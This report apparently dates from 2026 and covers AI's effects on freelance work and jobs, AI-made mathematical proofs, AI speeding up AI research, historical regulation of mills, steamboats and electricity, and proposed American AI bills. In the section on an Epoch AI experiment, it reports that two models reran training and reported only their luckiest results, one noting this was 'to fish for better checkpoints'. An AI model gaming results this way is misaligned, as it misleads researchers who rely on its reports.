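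A score of 41.3% does not mean that AI can do 41.3% of jobs, or even that clients would save 41.3% of their costs, because somebody has to find out which projects failed. To use invented but plausible prices, suppose a client pays $150 for an AI attempt and $100 for an expert to check it, then hires a professional for $580 if the attempt fails. At a 2.5% success rate, the average cost is $250 + 0.975 × $580 = $816, far more than hiring the professional at once. At 41.3%, it is about $590, almost the same as hiring the professional at once. The client saves money only above about 43%. At these prices, AI could improve enormously for a year with almost no economic effect, and then a small further improvement could change many clients' decisions.

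Checking is also hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that matched human judges on older models, but it scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, while people scored the model at 6.3%. To catch the fake bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look at the shapes. AI systems were still weak at using such software.

The index leaves out work that can't be delivered as a file, including nursing, building and most management. Its projects also come with a written brief, whereas many jobs consist largely of working out what a client or colleague wants. Tasks that are harder for people are not necessarily harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety found that AI was no less successful on projects that took professionals longer, and that it still could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music.

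### Jobs and young workers

If AI were replacing workers, young people might be affected first, because employers can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen examined records up to July 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by about 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Employment fell mostly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks.

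One explanation for the fall in young workers' employment is that AI replaces what graduates learn from textbooks more easily than what experienced workers learn on the job. But American interest rates also rose sharply from March 2022, and technology companies were cutting back after overhiring during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen compared workers within the same firm, which rules out causes that affected all of a firm's staff equally. The pattern also remained when they left out technology companies. The timing still fits the AI explanation poorly, since young developers' employment began to fall around the end of 2022, and fewer than 4% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI even in September 2023. AI probably accounts for some of the later fall, but not for its beginning.

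Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found much smaller effects in Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official pay records. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, they could rule out an average effect on earnings or hours of more than 1%. An average that small could still hide losses among beginners, and both studies predate the models of 2026.

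American companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas in Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. American employers lay off or dismiss around 1.7 million people in a typical month, so these cuts were about 1% of the six-month total. The true number could be higher or lower, because some companies may blame AI for cuts caused by weak sales, while others may cut jobs because of AI and not mention it. The count also leaves out beginners whom companies never hired because of AI.

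### Mathematics, where computers can check the answer

AI has advanced furthest in mathematics. Once a proof is in a formal language, a computer can check every step, so nobody has to rely on a human or an unreliable AI to judge it.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. It proves that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, on the invariant subspace problem. The problem was whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional separable complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole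 space, into itself, and Claude built an operator that does not.

People contributed different amounts to these results.

| Result in 2026 | What AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | Found the proof | Organised the search; whether the method came from a mathematician is in dispute |
| Navier–Stokes without an outside force | Helped heavily with the proof | Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge led the work |
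| Invariant subspace problem | Found the counterexample | Anthropic's researchers confirmed it |
| One case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture | A team of agents did the work | Carlo Pagano, a mathematician, guided them |

Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted its method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, a person supplied an important idea and AI carried it out. The invariant subspace result is the clearest case of AI replacing the mathematician in finding a proof. But people had posed all of these problems decades earlier and agreed that they mattered, so the results are weaker evidence that AI can choose a good question.

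### Research without an automatic check

Improvements in AI training methods can be measured, but luck can affect the measurement. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a better training method without help. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent method by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The models had not seen the paper describing that method.

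OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by adapting older techniques. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the luckiest results, and Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Repeated attempts can raise the best score on a noisy test, but they would not get a false proof past a proof checker.

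Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper in training. They still failed to match its results, so carrying out a known idea was difficult too. This was a single task, and Owen and Bye expect later models to do better because they saw very fast progress over the previous year.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result. They gave agents two research questions that human researchers had answered in work not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that researchers in other sciences use AI heavily but get less help from it with laboratory experiments.

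### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

AI could speed up AI research without being able to do it alone. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's internal measure of its models' abilities had risen at a steady rate. DeepMind attributed the unusual strength of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment.

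Koray Kavukcuoglu, described as the company's chief, gave a different impression weeks later. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing abilities. Here the term means AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors, though it can also mean AI building them with no human help. The *Technical primer* that the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, published on 30 November finds that people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue. The October report deserves more weight than the interview because it is based on measurements, though one of them may have changed since.

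Anthropic gave METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, 11 weeks of access to staff and internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of the question, though Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how METR analysed the tests, and was only 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current speed-up to AI.

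If the pace doubled, AI must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why by applying the equation for producing ideas to a single company. Suppose models improve by four points a year, two from more computing power and two from better methods. To gain eight points while computing power still adds two, researchers must get six from better methods, three times as many as before. They also need computing power to test their ideas. If experiments and researchers' labour matter equally, progress in methods rises with the square root of labour, so three times the progress takes nine times the labour. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, puts the necessary speed-up at roughly tenfold, because discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones.

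Anthropic's speed-up could have another cause. In the comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason step by step. Anthropic's improvement sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, so it may have benefited from the same kind of training later. METR's account partly allows for this, since it gives other causes a larger role in late 2025 and AI a larger role now. But outsiders cannot check the evidence for that shift.

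Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a doubled pace rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power will stop AI from speeding up research. A shortage could still do so later, when researchers have more ideas than they can test.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a different measure, the company's record of pretraining loss, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before any later training in particular skills. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and then at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times faster. If the losses are in natural logarithms, as is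 usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2% a year in the first period and at a rate of 17% a year in the second.

The change looks more dramatic than the progress people noticed because it followed a slower period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses, although GPT-5.2 was much more capable. Most of the gain came from later training. OpenAI also measured the loss on a small amount of its own code.

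The acceleration may have a cause other than AI. The anonymous commenter gw (2026) proposes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled for two years to train larger models, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. That would cause a sudden drop in loss without any help from AI. Such a drop would be hard to repeat, so figures from the next year should help show which explanation is right.

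### Forecasts of AI that outperforms professionals

Forecasters disagree by decades about when AI might outperform people. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) when AI would beat the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming it happens this century. Cotra calculates that extending Anthropic's current acceleration would bring superintelligence within a year, though she calls this extrapolation naive.

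The institute set a very high bar, since a single occupation that was hard to automate could delay the date by years after most office work had changed. It also asked its questions before the mathematical results and before the best Remote Labor Index score passed 40%. A forecaster would now have good reason to choose an earlier date, but could infer little from either result about the occupations that are hardest to automate.

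### How the results fit the six views

| View | Results it explains well | Results that trouble it |
|---|---|---|
| AI will spread slowly | Famous proofs alongside few job losses | AI completing whole freelance projects |
| AI will speed up growth | Faster progress at Anthropic | Failed independent research; less help in laboratories |
| Workers need new protections | Fewer young workers in exposed occupations | No measurable loss of pay or hours in Denmark |
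| AI may spread even if it harms people | Companies giving AI more research while warning of the danger | Rivals publishing secret data to help agree on limits |
| Early adopters will pull ahead | AI companies speeding up their own research | Customers in many countries buying the same models |
| No past technology is a good guide | AI helping to design its successors | AI taking over some tasks and leaving others to people |

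The companies' behaviour only partly fits the farming comparison, because they can share information with their rivals, which early farmers could not do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own loss record and wrote that AI must not improve itself without human oversight. But Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that a limit on pretraining loss would push companies towards other kinds of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of ability.

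Freelance work fits least well with the view that AI will spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption mainly because organisations need time to change how they work, but a client who buys an animation from a freelancer can buy it from an AI system without reorganising anything. Freelancers' fees should therefore fall well before salaries in hospitals or law firms do. If AI completes most freelance projects and fees still do not fall, clients are probably paying for something that the index does not measure, such as a person who takes responsibility for mistakes.

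## What earlier regulation suggests about preparing for AI

Freelancers' fees may take years to show how fast AI is replacing people, and governments have to decide before then how much to prepare. People who take policy lessons from history usually cite successful reforms and leave out how long they took. Reforms in Britain's mills, on American steamboats and in the electricity industry often took decades.

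### Children in British cotton mills

In 1800 about 20,000 apprentices worked in British cotton mills, according to UK Parliament's *Early factory legislation*. Many were orphans whom poor-law officials had sent far from home, often before the age of ten. Manchester doctors had raised the alarm in 1784, after an outbreak of fever at a mill owned by Sir Robert Peel. Peel later entered Parliament, and in 1802 he persuaded it to pass the first factory act. The act banned night work for apprentices, limited their day to 12 hours and required some schooling.

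Parliament left enforcement to local visitors chosen by magistrates, and many of them knew the mill owners socially. Innes finds in *Origins of the Factory Acts* that magistrates gradually stopped appointing visitors and that owners stopped registering their mills. Peel was one of the few who kept registering. In 1819 Parliament banned children under nine from cotton mills. But a magistrate could inspect a mill only after two witnesses had sworn that it was breaking the law, and by 1825 there had been two prosecutions.

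In 1833 Parliament gave the job of enforcing factory law to four salaried inspectors, who could enter any working mill and impose penalties. The act, as reproduced on The Victorian Web, limited younger children to nine hours of work a day and 48 a week. UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act* notes that the four men had 4,000 mills to cover and that evasion was widespread. If they divided the mills equally, an inspector who visited four every working day would have needed about a year to see all of his.

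The number of children in textile factories fell from 56,000 to 33,000 in the years after the 1833 law, according to *Factory Acts*, a university wiki page. The law probably didn't cause all of this decline. *Child Labor and the Division of Labor* (Galbi, 1997) found that children's share of cotton mill jobs had already fallen significantly before 1833. Early mills hired children because adults without factory experience were not very productive, and by the 1830s many adults had that experience.

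The economic historian Carolyn Tuttle notes that factory owners had long claimed they needed child labour to stay competitive. They also predicted that a ten-hour day would ruin them. Parliament granted it to women and teenagers in textile mills in 1847 and tightened the law in 1850 and 1853, and the predicted ruin did not follow. The delay harmed the children who worked in the mills. An apprentice who was nine in 1802 was 40 when the inspectors started work and 54 when the ten-hour day became law.

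Even so, the failed act of 1802 helped later reformers. Innes writes that they could argue Parliament had already accepted responsibility for factory conditions, which left only the questions of how far to go and how to enforce the rules.

### Exploding steamboats

American steamboats began carrying paying passengers in 1807. In 1816 a boiler on the *Washington* burst on the Ohio River and killed several people. Congress considered a safety law in 1824, after an explosion in New York harbour, but did not pass one.

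In 1830, when nobody was sure why boilers burst, the federal government began paying the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out. Its members built small boilers and burst them on purpose. By 1836 they had shown that ordinary steam pressure was enough to cause an explosion, ruled out some popular theories about explosive gases, and drafted detailed rules for Congress.

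Congress acted in July 1838, less than three months after the *Moselle* blew up at Cincinnati and killed more than a hundred people. But it ignored most of the Institute's advice. The law required an inspection every six months but did not specify a test or a maximum pressure, and it did not require engineers to have a licence. Local judges appointed the inspectors, and boat owners paid them a fee for each inspection, so an inspector had little reason to be strict. The commissioner of patents estimated that 233 explosions killed 2,563 people from 1816 to the end of 1848.

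The law of 1852 was much stricter. The president appointed nine supervising inspectors. Engineers and pilots needed licences, which inspectors could revoke. Every year an inspector had to fill each boiler with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times the working limit, so a boiler meant to run at 100 pounds per square inch had to hold 150. Water barely expands when metal gives way, so a weak boiler would crack and leak during the test instead of exploding later with passengers aboard.

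Deaths from explosions fell by well over half in the years after the law passed, but they did not stop. In 1865 the *Sultana*, carrying several times as many people as it was licensed for, exploded on the Mississippi with a hastily patched boiler and killed more than 1,100. Passengers and crew had also died in the years before the law passed, including 16 years in which the government knew a good deal about how to make boilers safer.

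### Electric shocks, prices and farms

Electricity caused three separate problems, and governments dealt with them at very different speeds.

Safety was the most urgent concern. By 1881 electric lighting had begun to kill people, and in 1884 New York State ordered companies in its largest cities to bury their wires. The companies mostly ignored the order. In October 1889 the lineman John Feeks died in a tangle of wires above a Manhattan street, in front of a lunchtime crowd, and city workers soon began cutting down dangerous lines.

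Insurers did more about fires because they were paying for buildings that bad wiring burned down, and they could refuse to cover a building without waiting for a legislature to act. In 1894 they funded a laboratory in Chicago, later called Underwriters Laboratories, to test electrical equipment. Five sets of wiring rules were in use by 1895, and in 1897 insurers, engineers and manufacturers agreed on a single national code. Many cities later made it law.

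High prices took longer to address. Power companies were becoming local monopolies, and some bribed city councils for the right to run lines. In 1907 New York and Wisconsin set up commissions to regulate their prices, and most states followed. Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's electricity company, had asked for state regulation in 1898, partly because it would protect companies from competition and city ownership. The economists George Stigler and Claire Friedland concluded in 1962 that the commissions had hardly affected prices before 1937. Large holding companies also escaped state control by operating across state lines, until Congress restricted them in 1935. The delay hurt customers and the small investors who lost their savings when Insull's group collapsed in 1932.

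Farms waited longest for electricity. In 1935 only about one American farm in ten was connected to a power line, because companies thought long rural lines would be unprofitable. That year President Roosevelt created an agency to lend money for building them. The agency first hoped to lend to power companies, but they showed little interest, so it turned to cooperatives owned by farmers. By the mid-1950s more than nine farms in ten had electricity. Before they were connected, farm families had pumped water and washed clothes by hand for decades after people in towns had stopped.

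| Problem | Counted from | First law | Measure that worked | Years to that measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children in mills | Fever outbreak, 1784 | 1802 | Salaried inspectors, 1833 | 49 |
| Steamboat boilers | The *Washington*, 1816 | 1838 | Pressure tests and licences, 1852 | 36 |
| Electric shocks and fires | Early deaths, 1881 | 1884 | National wiring code, 1897 | 16 |
| Farms without power | Edison's power station, 1882 | 1935 | Loans to cooperatives, 1935 | 53 |

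The delay was shortest when the harm was costing a rich industry money. Mill children had no vote, and families who lost someone on a steamboat had little influence over its owner. A few cases cannot prove that the influence of those harmed determined the delay, but this explanation fits them better than the idea that governments get faster over time.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem for regulation in general. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

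Japan's electricity grid shows how early technical choices can last. In the 1890s Tokyo bought German generators that ran at 50 cycles a second, and Osaka bought American ones that ran at 60. Either city could have switched cheaply then, but nobody had a strong reason to care. The eastern and western halves of the country still use different frequencies. Because of this, the west could send only a little electricity to help when the 2011 earthquake shut down power stations in the east.

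*Radical Optionality* describes the same dilemma for AI. Governments may stifle innovation or lock in bad rules if they act too early, and may no longer be able to do much if they act too late. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse. For AI, that could mean a testing rule that expires after three years unless legislators renew it.

Ignorance explains much less of the delay in regulating mills and boilers. Doctors knew in 1784 that mills were making children ill, and the Franklin Institute had drafted boiler rules two years before Congress passed a weak law. Better forecasts of AI's effects would therefore solve only part of the problem. Governments also need inspectors who don't depend on the companies they inspect, and some way to penalise delay by the people who could prevent the harm.

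### What each view recommends

The views of AI's future lead to different priorities, but several share some practical measures.

| View | Main recommendation | Outside checks on AI companies | Limits on the pace of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will spread slowly | Promote diffusion and resilience | Yes | No |
| AI will speed up growth | Prepare before a rapid change | Yes | Yes, if countries agree |
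| Workers need new protections | Protect incomes and bargaining power | Yes, in OpenAI's version | Not central |
| AI may spread even if it harms people | Coordinate against harmful competition | Yes | Yes |
| Early adopters will pull ahead | Lead in adoption | Some, mostly voluntary | No |

The view that no past technology is a good guide to AI favours measures that work in many possible futures, but it does not point to any one policy. Outside checks are the clearest point of agreement. Even people who mainly want their country to win have reasons to support some of these checks. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) makes resilience and risk management core parts of a competitive national strategy.

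The sharpest conflict is about how many people should have powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say in their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that compromise will not settle it. Freely available models help schools and hospitals defend themselves, but would make a superintelligent AI system harder to contain. Restricting the models would have the opposite effects. They therefore recommend starting with "no regret" policies, which help however AI turns out. These include warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government.

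### The case for preparing early

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. People would walk on the Moon in 1929. The first atomic bomb test would come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert wrote afterwards that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

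The danger in this example comes from uneven speed. If technology moves ten times faster and people do not, it is as if technology kept its usual pace and everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Elections, treaties and court cases would also take as long as they do now.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that advanced AI would solve some of the problems it caused. There is little point in searching by hand for new drugs if AI will soon do it far better. But some dangers may arrive before AI can help with them, and some solutions are available only for a limited time. The United States and China might agree now that whichever builds superintelligence first will share the benefits, because neither knows who will win, and most governments would prefer a guaranteed fifth of the gains to a one-in-five chance of everything. A country that had already won would have no reason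 to offer such a deal.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think a rapid change this century is more likely than not, but not certain. They argue that waiting for certainty is like waiting to see smoke before buying home insurance, and that much of the preparation requires little sacrifice. That is true of some of their proposals, such as training officials to use AI, or agreeing in advance to treat AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers as a sign that the rapid change has begun. But they also consider slowing AI down, which would sacrifice a great deal if the danger turned out to be small.

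They also concede that a careful forecaster in 1925 could not have predicted most of the century's major problems. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, and it is why they favour measures that improve decisions in general over detailed plans for particular technologies.

### The case against drastic measures

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that governments should prepare, but oppose what they call extraordinary interventions. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they count a measure as extraordinary if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies that did not cause the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the case for it needs to be.

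They worry most that controls on AI would escalate. AI has no bottleneck like the enriched uranium needed for a nuclear bomb, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. A government determined to keep dangerous abilities from spreading would have to license models, then restrict downloads, then perhaps control what researchers publish. A single discovery that made training cheaper could still defeat these controls.

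Encryption is their main precedent. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of software that scrambles messages, proposed a way for officials to read private communications, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Judges and the government eventually undid most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

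This is a fair warning about rules based on imagined harms, but the steamboat law of 1852 is a counterexample. It restricted every owner of a passenger steamer, including those whose boilers had never burst, and it saved many lives. But by then thousands of people had died and engineers understood the cause. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest where a government still has time to learn from accidents.

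### Thirty years of change in three

Whether governments have time to prepare depends on the pace of change. Suppose biology is about to make what would ordinarily be thirty years of progress. Two-thirds of the way through, a laboratory accident shows everyone the danger. By the end, a small group with modest training can make a deadly virus. Governments need four years to build good defences, such as checks on DNA orders, sewage monitoring for new diseases, and factories that can switch quickly to vaccines.

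At the ordinary pace, the accident happens in year 20. If a government starts work then, its defences are ready by year 24, six years before it needs them. Waiting for evidence is sensible, because the government learns which defences to build and loses nothing.

If AI makes biology ten times faster, the accident happens in year 2 and the danger arrives in year 3. The next table shows how long people would be unprotected with and without limits on AI models, assuming the limits would delay the danger by six months.

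| When work on defences begins | Defences ready | Time unprotected | With limits on models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year before the speed-up | Year 3 | None | None |
| As the speed-up begins | Year 4 | 1 year | 6 months |
| After the accident | Year 6 | 3 years | 2½ years |

In this example, starting early matters far more than anything else, which supports MacAskill and Moorhouse's view on timing. The example also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for defences, because limits on models do little for a government that waited for the accident before acting. But if limits gave a government that was slightly late six extra months, they would halve the danger. They help most when a government is already building its defences.

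The result depends on the invented dates. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, none of which comes from a computer. If the need for these delayed attackers until year 5, a government that waited for the accident would leave people unprotected for one year instead of three. If the speed-up never came, the defences would still help against natural epidemics, but the limits would have delayed useful research without any benefit.

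### Bills in Congress

American politicians are responding to AI faster than their predecessors responded to boilers. In September 2026, a coalition including Consumer Reports and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate for binding safety standards, citing that summer's "wave of multi-agent AI incidents". But passing a law is harder, and *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported the next day that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

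*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced models that existed by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws. The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding, with no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, the only one with a Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models harm third parties, and let officials limit how fast models' abilities grow.

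Like the factory inspectors of 1833, the SAFE AI Act's evaluators would work for the government. The other two bills rely on independent organisations to check companies. Underwriters Laboratories showed that private testers can do this well, but insurers funded it, and they lost money if it passed a bad product. If AI companies could choose and pay their own testers, the arrangement would be closer to the failed steamboat law of 1838.

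Liability could give AI companies the same motive to prevent accidents that fire insurers had. But it was not enough on steamboats, where boilers kept bursting even after the 1838 law treated an explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence. Liability probably works better when an insurer has enough money at stake to check the equipment beforehand.

Hashim and colleagues think the SAFE AI Act's biggest weakness is delay. The government could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. That is quick by the standards of factory law, but if change came ten times faster than normal, those 18 months would bring as much change as fifteen years normally do.

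### Anthropic's training delay

Companies can act sooner than Congress. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the law require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the overall pace of progress. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its makers intend). According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic therefore acted earlier than Congress did in 1838, when it legislated after accidents had already happened.

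Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That narrow gap also limits what the delay can achieve, since rivals can keep training in the meantime. He rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the United States could pause alone without losing its lead.

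Amodei hopes that good practices will spread by example, partly because talented people prefer to work for responsible companies. Peel's experience is discouraging, because other mill owners stopped registering their mills even though he continued. In 1831 the sponsor of another factory bill told Parliament that large, law-abiding mills could not compete with small ones that worked through the night. The owners of the large mills therefore wanted a law that bound everyone, and Anthropic has a similar reason to want legislation.

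Anthropic's idea of a good law may still be a weak one. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged that a draft the company circulated in October was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act as it then stood, and thought it might even make a dangerous model harder to block. Amodei's November proposals go further, but they are an outline, not yet a bill. Peel sincerely wanted better conditions for apprentices, but his act failed because nobody independent of the mill owners had the job of enforcing it.
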